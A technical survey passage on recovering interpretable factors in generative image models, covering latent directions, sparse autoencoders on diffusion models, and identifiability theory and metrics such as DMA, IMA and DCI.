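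The learned direction adds a smile, but He and colleagues found that strengthening it also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and gender. They edited 32 photographs and used a face-recognition network to compare each face before and after the edit. The average similarity was 0.238, compared with 0.943 when the photographs passed through the model without an edit. An explanation that attributed the smile to this direction would leave out its other effects.

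Researchers later looked for bottleneck directions without using text. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes a method by Park and colleagues that uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each bottleneck activation changes when each number in the noisy image changes slightly. The method picks the input directions with the largest effect on the bottleneck. But the Jacobian differs from image to image, so a direction found for one image may have a different effect on another. Tinaz and colleagues consider most of these techniques too narrow to explain a model's activations as a whole, since each addresses a particular editing task. He and colleagues use the method of Kwon and colleagues mainly as a baseline.

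### Translating latent coordinates into groups

The methods above assume that a factor corresponds to a straight line in the latent space. Esser and colleagues show that this can fail in an autoencoder, a model whose encoder compresses an image and whose generator rebuilds it. Images generated from points on a straight line between two encoded images contained ghostly traces. They add a second network T that translates the latent coordinates z into new coordinates y = T(z), in which straight lines give clean images.

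T is invertible, so T⁻¹(y) recovers the original z exactly. The new coordinates y are split into one group for each factor (y₁, y₂ and so on) and a residual group y₀ for everything else. To intervene on a factor, one changes only its group and computes g(T⁻¹(y)). The autoencoder needs no retraining, and T takes coordinates as input, not images.

Training uses pairs of images that share one property, such as two pictures of the same kind of animal. If a pair shares property k, its two versions of group yₖ should be similar and all its other groups should be unrelated. For images a and b, the loss is

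Σⱼ ‖yⱼᵃ‖² + Σⱼ≠ₖ ‖yⱼᵇ‖² + ‖yₖᵇ − ρyₖᵃ‖² ÷ (1 − ρ²) − log|det T′(zᵃ)| − log|det T′(zᵇ)|.

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the shared group should be. The last two terms measure how much T stretches or shrinks the space around each point. They prevent T from reducing the other terms by shrinking every coordinate towards zero.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and each coordinate has a variance of 1. In the shared group k, a coordinate adds an average of about 0.05 to the third term if it is identical in both images and about 9.5 if it is unrelated. In any other group, image b's coordinate adds an average of 1 either way. Training therefore moves what the pair shares into group k and everything else out of it.

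Esser and colleagues choose the size of each group before training, by measuring how strongly the original coordinates correlate within the pairs for each property. On coloured handwritten digits, they divided an autoencoder's 64 coordinates into 12 for the digit, 19 for its colour and 33 for the rest. The same calculation on a digit classifier gave 22 to the digit and 11 to colour. A classifier has little use for colour, while an autoencoder needs it to rebuild the picture.

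Esser and colleagues intervened by swapping groups between images. When they combined the animal group from one picture with the residual group from another, the generator drew the kind of animal in the first picture, looking the same way as the animal in the second. In fashion photographs, a swap transferred one person's appearance to someone in a different pose. They support both results with example images but give no success rate.

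Collecting pairs for each property takes work. With one shortcut, the user provides only two sketches, such as one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program then redraws every training image in both styles, producing pairs that differ in roundness.

T can also learn without pairs, by making all the new coordinates independent and normally distributed. A person then has to work out what the coordinates mean, and the problem of rotated coordinates returns. In this setting, Esser and colleagues computed a direction for beards by averaging the difference between faces with and without one. In three of the four examples they show, adding a beard also changed the person's gender, so T had not separated the two. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the training photographs.

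### How a sparse autoencoder works

Pairs and labels limit the search to properties that someone thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, which needs neither, is a small network that represents a model's activations using a few active units out of many. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one concept. They used sparse autoencoders on language models before image generators.

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. Suppose a layer has two activations and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could come from the first two concepts together, but they are also twice the third direction. An autoencoder limited to one active unit would have to use the third.

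Let h be the d activations at one location in the image and s the values of n units, with n much larger than d. The version that Tinaz and colleagues use computes

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec s + b

and trains the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖².

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ. Column i of W_dec is the direction that unit i contributes. In the second part of the loss, e is the remaining error h − ĥ, and ê is an estimate of that error built from units that have been inactive for a long time. This term trains the inactive units, many of which would otherwise never become active again.

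He and colleagues use an older version without TopK. Their loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖s‖₁, where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the units' absolute values, so every active unit adds to the loss.

Neither loss depends on what a unit means or how it affects the image, so researchers need to test the units by intervention. They add a multiple of a unit's direction to h during generation and look at the result. Most add the direction to the original activations instead of replacing them with ĥ, because ĥ leaves out part of what h contains.

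### Results on image generators

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), the model needs only one to four denoising steps. Surkov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the updates made by certain blocks of the U-Net, meaning each block's output minus its input. He and colleagues report that Surkov and colleagues changed the generated image by changing individual units in this model. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, report that Surkov and colleagues also generated images from units alone. However, researchers can't study how concepts develop during denoising in a model that needs only one step.

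Tinaz and colleagues studied that development in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they ran for 50 steps. They collected activations from 200,000 prompts and trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps, each turning 1,280 activations into 5,120 units. To label the units, they generated 40,000 more images and used existing vision programs to outline the objects in them. They named a unit after an object if the area where the unit was active overlapped enough with the object's outline.

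The labelled units roughly predicted the layout at the first step, when the model's estimate of the image still showed nothing recognisable. Predicted and actual object areas overlapped by about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. By the middle step the predictions had almost stopped improving.

To test whether the units also control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They added the directions of all units labelled with that object inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They did this for ten objects, including a dog, a book and a banana. To change the style, they added one unit's direction everywhere, using units for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes on 1,000 prompts. The last column of the table measures how much a style edit changed the image's appearance, with higher numbers for larger changes.

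| Time of intervention | Object in the intended quarter | Image closer to the intended style | Visible change from a style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance would put the object in the correct quarter of the image 25 per cent of the time. The layout can therefore be changed early on but is mostly fixed by the middle stage. In one example, a middle-stage intervention was meant to move a large book to the upper left, but it turned a teacup there into a second book.

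The figures for style are less informative than they look, because an edit counted as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the style by any amount. Even in the middle stage, the average similarity rose only from 0.199 to 0.220. Early edits passed this test 69 per cent of the time, although Tinaz and colleagues found that these edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style.

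The strength of the layout interventions also varied, from 4,000 in the early stage to 400 in the middle, so differences between the stages may partly reflect intervention strength. Early interventions had to be strong because the U-Net's skip connections bypass the bottleneck.

A more serious problem for explanation is that the bottleneck autoencoders, with 20 active units per location, accounted for only 57 to 63 per cent of the variance in the activations. Each autoencoder also covers only one step, so its units have no fixed counterparts at other steps. An explanation that uses a "painting" unit has to specify the step, and Tinaz and colleagues could match units across steps only by comparing their labels.

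Shabalin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the activations of a much larger model, FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters and uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Ordinary training failed because more than 99 per cent of the autoencoder's units never became useful. A few dozen directions contained most of the variance in the activations, and the autoencoder used its units to represent those. After the researchers rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, fewer than 30 per cent of the units were inactive. Their main autoencoder had 64,000 units, of which 64 could be active at a time. They used a language model to name the units.

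The intervention added a unit's direction to part of the image during the first five of seven steps. The picture often changed to match the unit's name, but only if the prompt already suggested something similar. A unit for anime style changed the output for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a direction removed only small details. These results are examples without a success rate, but they suggest that a unit's effect depends on what else is in the picture, which a name like "anime style" doesn't convey.

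### Starting from concepts that people have named

Without labels, a unit may be active for a mixture of properties that occur together. He and colleagues point out that a smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so it is unclear which unit should count as "smiling". Their method, CASL, uses text descriptions to connect units with chosen concepts:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns the 512 activations at each location of a U-Net's bottleneck into 65,536 units.
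2. For each concept, a linear map learns to turn the unit values into a change Δh that adds the concept to the image. Training uses 1,000 photographs and the same kind of CLIP-based loss as the method of Kwon and colleagues.
3. The units with the largest weights in this map count as the concept's units. To intervene, one computes Δh from the chosen units alone, multiplied by a strength.

He and colleagues changed one unit at a time and used a classifier to score the attributes of the generated faces. From these scores they computed the editing precision ratio, which is the average change in the score for the intended attribute divided by the average change in the scores for other attributes. In a separate test, they trained classifiers to detect each attribute from the values of one unit or 16 units, where guessing would be right half the time.

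| Attribute | Precision ratio, one CASL unit | Best ratio of five other editing methods | Detection from one unit | Detection from 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67% | 99% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 68% | 82% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 66% | 86% |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 76% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 68% | 94% |

Only the advantage for smiling is large. The other gaps are at most 0.13, and the results come from 32 images per attribute, with ratios that vary widely between images. For a big nose, one unit changed the intended score barely more than it changed the other scores on average.

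The detection results also show that one unit contains only part of the information about an attribute, yet editing several units at once made the edits less precise. A concept can therefore be spread over several units even when changing just one gives the most precise edit. The change to the image comes from the map learned in the second step, not from the unit's own direction in the autoencoder, so a successful edit is evidence about the map as much as about the unit.

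El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, decide what each unit means before training. Their method works on the prompt embedding, the list of numbers that a text encoder passes to the image model, in this case Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote about 1,500 prompts combining attributes such as hair colour, pose and a held object. Each concept gets a block of ten numbers, which is the same in every prompt that contains the concept and zero in every other prompt. If Y holds these blocks and X the prompt embeddings, with one column per prompt, training minimises

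‖X − W ReLU(Y)‖

over the matrix W and the non-zero entries of Y. The method needs no encoder and no penalty on active units, because the choice of concepts already fixes which entries are zero.

The researchers then cleared one concept's block and filled in another's. Replacing brown hair with blond gave the right hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including settings where the training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes. In other examples, they removed a gun from someone's hand, added a cup of coffee and replaced the coffee with a cola.

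El Harzli and colleagues note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. The method also explains only what the prompt contributes, not the details that the prompt leaves open and the image model determines during denoising.

### Thousands of units and no natural number of them

The autoencoders above have between 5,120 and 65,536 units, while a dSprites image has only five factors and 4,096 pixels. El Harzli and colleagues list related problems reported in earlier research: one unit may mix several concepts, one concept may be split among several units, and large autoencoders often give unstable results, with no standard set of units that matches the concepts.

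He and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 8,192 and 262,144 units on the same activations. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, from 0.093 to 0.006 overall, so there was no size at which it stopped improving. They chose 65,536 units to balance performance and efficiency. The number of units whose average activity exceeded a set threshold grew from about 520 in the smallest autoencoder to about 1,020 in the largest, so an estimate of how many concepts the model uses would depend on the autoencoder's size.

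Even if an explanation of a single image covers only the active units, it can still be long. The bottleneck in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 64 locations, so with 20 active units at each, up to 1,280 unit values describe one block at one step. Neighbouring locations often share units, and one can list just the ten most active, as Tinaz and colleagues do in their illustrations. But some of those units duplicate each other, and a few respond to a corner or edge of the picture whatever it shows.

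Supervision is a more direct answer, since the user decides how many concepts to name, and in the method of El Harzli and colleagues that number determines the size of the dictionary. But supervision can't reveal a factor that nobody thought to include, and finding such factors was the main reason for using sparse autoencoders without labels.

A third option is to keep the large dictionary and search it for the few units that matter to a given question. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this with the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo. To find the units for "horse", the method generates pictures of horses and other objects and uses a segmentation program to outline the object in each. It then scores every unit by its share of the total activity inside the horses minus its share inside the other objects. A unit with 4 per cent of the activity in horses and 1 per cent in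 the other objects would score 0.03.

The search then looks for the shortest list of top-scoring units, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier distinguish horse from background with 95 per cent of the accuracy it has when using the whole dictionary. The classifier only selects units. The explanation is tested by changing those units and observing the effect on generated images.

Baker tested the selected units for 20 kinds of object. Suppressing an object's units removed it from 68 per cent of the images that should have contained it and left 99 per cent of the other objects recognisable. Trying several suppression strengths on generated images raised removal to 83 per cent. SAeUron, an earlier method that searches for units and strength together, reached 94 per cent. Adding the units to pictures of other objects gave a precision ratio of up to 2.64, the best result in the comparison.

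ESSI's main advantage is that it selects units with about 9,000 times fewer calculations than SAeUron, which makes it practical to search for hundreds of concepts. However, this figure applies to the version with 68 per cent removal. Testing strengths on generated images reduces the difference to a factor of about eight.

Baker also tried CASL on SDXL Turbo, where it did poorly. Its precision ratios were between 0.5 and 0.7, so the edits changed the scores for other objects more than the score for the intended one. The original experiments used models of faces, animals and churches, and Baker attributes the difference to the change of model and concepts. Finding good units in one generator is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure will find usable ones in another.

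ESSI shortens the list, but the units still depend on the dictionary's size. Baker searched one published set of autoencoders, and a larger dictionary might split the horse units or replace them. Comparing the units' effects would be more informative than comparing the units themselves. If the units selected from two dictionaries both remove horses and leave everything else alone, an explanation that mentions horses holds for both, even if the two sets of units have little in common. None of these papers reports such a comparison. Even if the effects matched, showing that either set recovers the true factors would require further assumptions about how the data arose.

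## When the true factors can be recovered

Factors are identifiable if a method provably recovers them from the data, up to order and scale, under stated assumptions. Reordering or rescaling the factors does little harm to an explanation, since a coordinate that measures size in different units still measures size. Mixing factors does more harm, and the difficult part is ruling out coordinates that combine, for example, size with position.

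### Why examples alone are not enough

Suppose a generator g draws hearts from two independent coordinates with standard normal distributions, z₁ for size and z₂ for horizontal position. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁) ÷ √2.

A second generator takes w₁ and w₂, computes z₁ and z₂ from them, and runs g. The rotation leaves the joint distribution of the coordinates unchanged, as with the wall and floor colours earlier, so the two generators' outputs have exactly the same distribution. But raising w₁ by one unit raises both size and position by 0.71, while raising w₂ by one unit lowers size and raises position by 0.71 each.

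A heart with size 1 and position 0 is large in the first generator because z₁ is 1, and in the second because w₁ is 0.71 and w₂ is −0.71. Each explanation is accurate for its own generator, and no number of pictures can show which generator made the data. A person looking at latent traversals would see the difference at once, but only because people already know what size and position are.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Let z have at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions h such that

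- h(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j almost everywhere, so every new coordinate depends on every old one.

A representation that separates z must mix h(z), and a method that uses only outputs cannot determine which of the two to separate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that this result holds even with infinitely many examples.

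The theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated. If two independent coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1, converting each to a normal coordinate, rotating the pair and converting back gives two new coordinates that are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the originals. For example, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71) and finally (0.76, 0.24).

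The theorem only rules out a method that works on every dataset. A method can still succeed on data that suit its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some solutions over others. The uncorrelated noise in a VAE's encoder is one such bias.

### How much the random seed decides

To test how well such biases work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, including dSprites, Cars3D and Shapes3D. They compared β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three other VAE variants. Every model had the same network design and ten latent coordinates. They trained each method with six strengths of its extra penalty, using 50 random seeds for each strength.

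On average, the choice of method accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

The lucky runs are hard to recognise without labels, because the quantities that can be computed without them, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, had no consistent relation to the scores. The researchers then chose the best setting using one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model trained with another. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials when the score and dataset stayed the same. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the score changed too, which is barely better than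 chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study that adds images of a robot arm, has nearly the same figures.

As the penalties grew stronger, the coordinates sampled from the encoder's distribution during training generally became less correlated, as intended. But the encoder's means, which researchers usually take as the coordinates' values, generally became more correlated. A low total correlation during training is therefore poor evidence that the coordinate values cited in an explanation are independent.

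All of these models were VAEs with fixed ranges of settings, so other methods or settings might depend less on luck. But the problem persisted when Rasal and colleagues trained a newer design, the diffusion autoencoder, 25 times.

### Assumptions about the distribution of the factors

The theorem places no restrictions on the generator. The true factors can be recovered if they have a suitable distribution and the coordinates mix them only in a simple way. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions for doing this by looking for directions in an already trained model. The paper is mainly about explaining classifiers' decisions, but its theory applies to any encoder, and many of its experiments use VAE encoders.

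In their setting, z holds the values of K true factors and g is the process that made the data, such as the program that drew dSprites. A trained encoder f turns each image into K numbers. The method has to find a K × K matrix M, with one direction in each row, such that for every z

M f(g(z)) = P S z.

S is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each factor by a non-zero number, and P reorders them. If the factors are size and position, then (−2 × position, 0.5 × size) counts as a success, but (size + position, size − position) does not. No M can succeed unless the encoder's output is a linear mixture of the factors, f(g(z)) = Dz, where D is an invertible matrix.

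Two older techniques achieve this goal under different conditions:

- **PCA** recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, their variances are all different, and D preserves lengths and angles. M must also preserve lengths and angles and produce uncorrelated results.
- **Independent component analysis (ICA)**, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, recovers the factors if they are independent and at most one has a normal distribution. D can be any invertible matrix.

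Suppose size has variance 4 and position has variance 1. Coordinates rotated by 45 degrees have a covariance of (1 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1.5, which rules them out because PCA requires uncorrelated coordinates. If the variances are equal, the covariance is zero at every angle, and PCA cannot distinguish the true factors from rotated ones. ICA still can if both factors are uniform between −1 and 1. Their values fill a square, which becomes a diamond after a 45-degree turn. The rotated coordinates w₁ and w₂ depend on each other, since w₂ can only be 0 when w₁ has its largest value, at the diamond's right-hand corner. ICA fails for two normal factors because normal distributions have no corners.

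Neither condition is easy to meet with a generative model. Many generators use normally distributed coordinates, and Leemann and colleagues consider it unlikely that a trained network would store factors at right angles. ICA's guarantee also requires the factors to be mixed linearly. If the mixture can be any non-linear function, independence does not identify the factors, as in the example of the uniform coordinates.

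### Side information and pairs

More information about each example can replace the assumption that the data are a linear mixture of the factors. An identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses another observed variable, such as time, experimental conditions or a command sent to a robot. The factors must be independent once this variable is known, and their distributions must vary enough with it.

A linear case shows why this helps. Suppose two versions of a program drew the hearts, and each picture is marked with its version. Size and position are independent and normal in both versions. Both have variance 1 in the first version, while in the second, size has variance 4 and position still has variance 1. In the first version, the coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation of the axes. In the second, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates a covariance of −1.5. Only the original axes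 give uncorrelated coordinates in both versions.

For non-linear mixtures, the guarantee is that the factors can be recovered up to their order and an invertible change to each one. A coordinate for heart size might equal the cube of the size, so equal steps along it would not be equal changes in size. Someone explaining the model's output could still describe a higher value as a larger heart, after checking that the coordinate increases with size.

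Pairs of examples that differ in only a few factors can also help recover the true factors. If a heart moves but keeps its size, only one true coordinate changes, while both rotated coordinates change. A method that looks for a coordinate system in which few coordinates change within each pair will therefore favor the true one. This assumes that such pairs exist and that the factors that change vary from pair to pair. If size and position always changed together, the pairs would not help separate them.

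### Correlated factors

Factors in real data are often correlated. Tall people tend to be heavier, for example. Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, studied this by correlating pairs of factors in training data. They sampled two factors with probability proportional to

exp(−(z₁ − αz₂)² ÷ 2s²),

where α puts the factors on the same scale and s sets how closely they agree. If both run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.4, a combination in which they differ by 0.4 is 61 per cent as likely as one in which they are equal. If s is 0.1, it is only 0.03 per cent as likely. Leemann and colleagues summarise the main finding as a failure of current methods even when only two factors are correlated.

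If height and weight are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, two coordinates that record them separately have a total correlation of −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits. Their sum and difference, which describe overall bulk and build, are independent and so have a total correlation of zero. A method that penalises total correlation will therefore favour bulk and build over height and weight, the factors people would name. ICA and PCA can make the same error because they look for independent or uncorrelated directions.

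### Using the way factors change pixels

To recover correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues drop the assumptions about how often factor values occur together and make assumptions about how the factors change the image. The Jacobian J_g(z) records how a tiny change in each factor affects each pixel, with one row per pixel and one column per factor.

The process g has disjoint mechanisms if no pixel responds to more than one factor in any given image. The pixels that respond to a factor may differ from image to image. In a picture of a room, wall colour and floor colour meet this condition.

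In practice, one has the encoder f but not g. Leemann and colleagues therefore assume that the encoder is faithful, meaning that its output is a linear mixture of the factors, f(g(z)) = Dz, and that it does not respond to any small change to the image that no change in the factors could produce. Under this assumption, row k of D⁻¹J_f is column k of J_g divided by its squared length. One can therefore search the encoder for the pattern of pixels that each factor changes.

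Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) adjusts M so that the rows of MJ_f involve different pixels. It minimises the average over images of

‖A Aᵀ − I‖²,

where A contains the absolute values of MJ_f with each row scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. Imagine a picture with one wall pixel and one floor pixel. An encoder that mixes the two colours at 45 degrees has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their absolute values are identical, and the loss is 2. Undoing the mixture gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is 0. The frequencies of the colours play no part in this, so the result holds even if they are correlated or normally distributed.

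Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows factors to change the same pixels, provided that the columns of J_g are perpendicular. It uses the same loss without the absolute values. This criterion alone is too weak, because the two mixed rows above are already perpendicular. But if the wall's row is twice as long in another image, the mixed rows become (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). Their inner product is −1.5, so only the unmixed rows are perpendicular in both images. The theorem therefore requires two images between which each factor's row changes length by a different ratio.

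Leemann and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial datasets for which they could calculate a faithful encoder. The first had four bars. Three changed shade and one moved, so the factors affected separate pixels with equal strength. DMA recovered these factors perfectly, while IMA failed. The second had a single bar that changed colour, width and height on the canvas. IMA succeeded on this dataset and DMA failed, as the theorems predict.

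They then trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D with one pair of its six factors correlated (s = 0.4), and applied each method to the trained encoders. The table gives average DCI disentanglement scores when floor and background colour were correlated. DIP-VAE is a VAE variant that penalises correlations between coordinates.

| Model | Own coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
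| β-VAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

In the first row, DMA improved on β-VAE's own coordinates by 29 per cent, its largest gain in this experiment on the average over all six factors. The experiment also tested two other correlated pairs, making 12 combinations of model and pair. DMA had the best score in 11 of them, though in six of those the gain was 8 per cent or less. In the remaining combination, it lowered FactorVAE's score from 0.712 to 0.556. Most of the factors in these averages were uncorrelated, however. On the two correlated colours alone, the better of the two new methods raised β-VAE's score from 0.579 to 0.868.

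With normally distributed factors, the new methods kept a steady lead of about 0.145 over β-VAE until the correlation passed 0.85. The lead then vanished, possibly because β-VAE's encoder had merged the two factors, which no choice of M can then separate.

In a classifier trained on Shapes3D, ICA scored much higher than DMA when the factors were uncorrelated (0.652 against 0.369), but DMA scored higher at the three strongest correlations tested. In a test on photographs of birds, one DMA direction ran from black birds to white ones, but the photographs have no ground-truth factors to check the directions against. Both tests concern the concepts behind a classifier's decisions.

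### How realistic the assumptions are

Even simple drawings violate the conditions on pixels. When a heart grows or moves, both changes affect its rim, so size and position are not disjoint. Changes are more often perpendicular, but not always. If a long, thin ellipse leans to the right at 45 degrees, moving it right and moving it down change nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way, so the two columns of the Jacobian are almost parallel. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet their conditions and that the results worsen as the violations grow.

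The rendered rooms of Shapes3D suit the conditions fairly well, since the wall, floor and object occupy different areas. On MPI3D-real, which consists of photographs of a robot arm, all the scores were below 0.4. IMA raised β-VAE's scores, in one case from 0.277 to 0.349, but both new methods lowered β-TCVAE's scores for every correlated pair. The inspected β-VAE reconstructed the arm as a blur, which suggests that its encoder was not faithful, because it had not stored the arm's position properly.

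The assumptions are also hard to check without knowing the factors. One can test whether the rows of MJ_f are disjoint for a given encoder, but the guarantee depends on g, which nobody observes in a collection of photographs. The number of factors is usually unknown as well.

### Rotation

The condition f(g(z)) = Dz fails for a factor that rotates an object through a full circle, whatever the distribution of the factors. A heart looks the same at 0 and 360 degrees, so any encoder must give the same output for both, but Dz differs between the two angles because D is invertible. The Shapes3D experiments included orientation as a factor, but it runs from left to right without completing a circle.

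Replacing the angle θ with the pair (cos θ, sin θ) removes the jump, but neither PCA nor ICA can then identify the two coordinates. If all angles are equally common, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so PCA has no basis for choosing axes. They are also not independent, since their squares always add up to 1, so ICA's theorem doesn't apply. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because turning the pair's axes by 30 degrees only changes where the angle is measured from. Recovering rotation as a group of two coordinates is enough for an explanation, as long as the group contains nothing else and someone chooses which orientation counts as zero.

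Symmetric shapes cause a more serious problem, because their images don't fully determine their rotation. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn. No encoder can distinguish an ellipse at 10 degrees from one at 190, even if it is trained with labels. An encoder trained to minimise squared error on identical pictures, half labelled 10 and half labelled 190, would predict 100, which is 90 degrees away from both.

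An encoder can recover only (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) for an ellipse and (cos 4θ, sin 4θ) for a square, and β-VAE's rotation coordinates on dSprites have the matching number of cycles for each shape. The program that drew the dataset used one rotation factor for every shape, but the images determine rotation only up to each shape's symmetry. A low score for rotation may therefore reflect the choice of ground-truth factor as much as a fault in the model.

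### Identifiable coordinates for a frozen diffusion model

Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, applied the idea of side information to a diffusion model trained on videos. They froze the model, converted each video frame into its latent numbers, and trained a small network to turn those numbers into a few new coordinates. They aimed to recover the physical state of the scene, such as positions and velocities.

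The small network learns by contrast, using time or other side information to tell matching examples from mismatched ones. Sandilya and colleagues show that existing guarantees for this kind of training carry over to the frozen model. The main conditions are that:

- the model's latent numbers preserve everything about the physical state;
- the next value of each state variable is independent of the others, given the current state and the side information;
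- these values follow distributions from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal;
- the side information changes those distributions in enough different ways.

The learned coordinates then match the state variables up to order and an invertible change to each one.

They tested this on simulated videos of falling bodies, a robot study and a small two-legged robot called Microduck. R² measures how much of the variation in the true state can be predicted from all the coordinates together. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each state variable with one coordinate and averages the strength of their correlations. GCL is one of the two contrastive methods the guarantee covers.

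| System | R², GCL | MCC, GCL | MCC, iVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling bodies | 0.999 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| Robot study | 1.000 | 0.683 | 0.678 |
| Microduck | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.626 |

The coordinates contain nearly all the information about the state, but they don't match its variables one to one. For comparison, the coordinates w₁ and w₂, which mix size and position equally, would have an R² of 1 and an MCC of 0.71. A low MCC doesn't prove that coordinates are mixed, because the guarantee allows curved changes that also lower it. For example, the cube of a normally distributed factor has a correlation of only 0.77 with the factor itself. Still, Sandilya and colleagues interpret the gap between R² and MCC as a lack of one-to-one correspondence, which they expect when the conditions hold only approximately. The iVAE did about as well, so the results don't show that the frozen diffusion model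 is better at recovering the state. Sandilya and colleagues don't claim that it is, since their purpose was to add coordinates to an existing generator.

The coordinates were better at showing which state variables influence which others at the next moment. For falling bodies, the two contrastive methods that the guarantee covers recovered every link, while a third that it doesn't cover made some errors. However, this analysis used the known state variables to align the coordinates and relied on knowing how many influences each variable has. Neither piece of information is available for ordinary videos.

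For Microduck, the researchers also predicted how the robot would respond to changed commands. In 100 matched simulations, the predictions for a command to move backwards had the right direction and trend, but the predicted response was too small. This intervention changes a command, not a learned coordinate, so it doesn't establish that any single coordinate controls a single property of the frames the diffusion model generates.

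## Whether the model's concepts match the factors

The conditions that guarantee recovery of the true factors rarely hold exactly, so researchers have to check what each trained model has learned. They call a coordinate, direction or unit inside a model a "concept" if it tracks or controls some property. A concept may match one factor, mix several or correspond to nothing a person would name.

The best-known scores test the encoder by checking whether a coordinate carries information about a single factor. But only a test of the generator can support an explanation of its output. This test changes the coordinate and checks whether only that factor changes in the output. Testing the encoder is easier because a dataset like dSprites includes the factor values of its images, while someone has to measure the factor values of generated images.

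### The DCI scores

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposes three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Computing them requires encoding images with known factor values and training a regressor (a model that predicts a number) to estimate each factor from the coordinates. The regressor must also provide an importance Rᵢⱼ, which measures how much it relies on coordinate i to predict factor j.

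- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate is important for only one factor. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to factor j. With K factors, the coordinate scores Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ. This is 1 if it is important for a single factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance, so unused coordinates hardly count.
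- Completeness is high if a single coordinate is enough to predict each factor. The calculation is the same, but it uses each coordinate's share of a factor's importance.
- Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower values are better.

Suppose a model has two coordinates, and the regressors for size and position report these importances:

| | Size | Position | Disentanglement |
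|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0.56 | |

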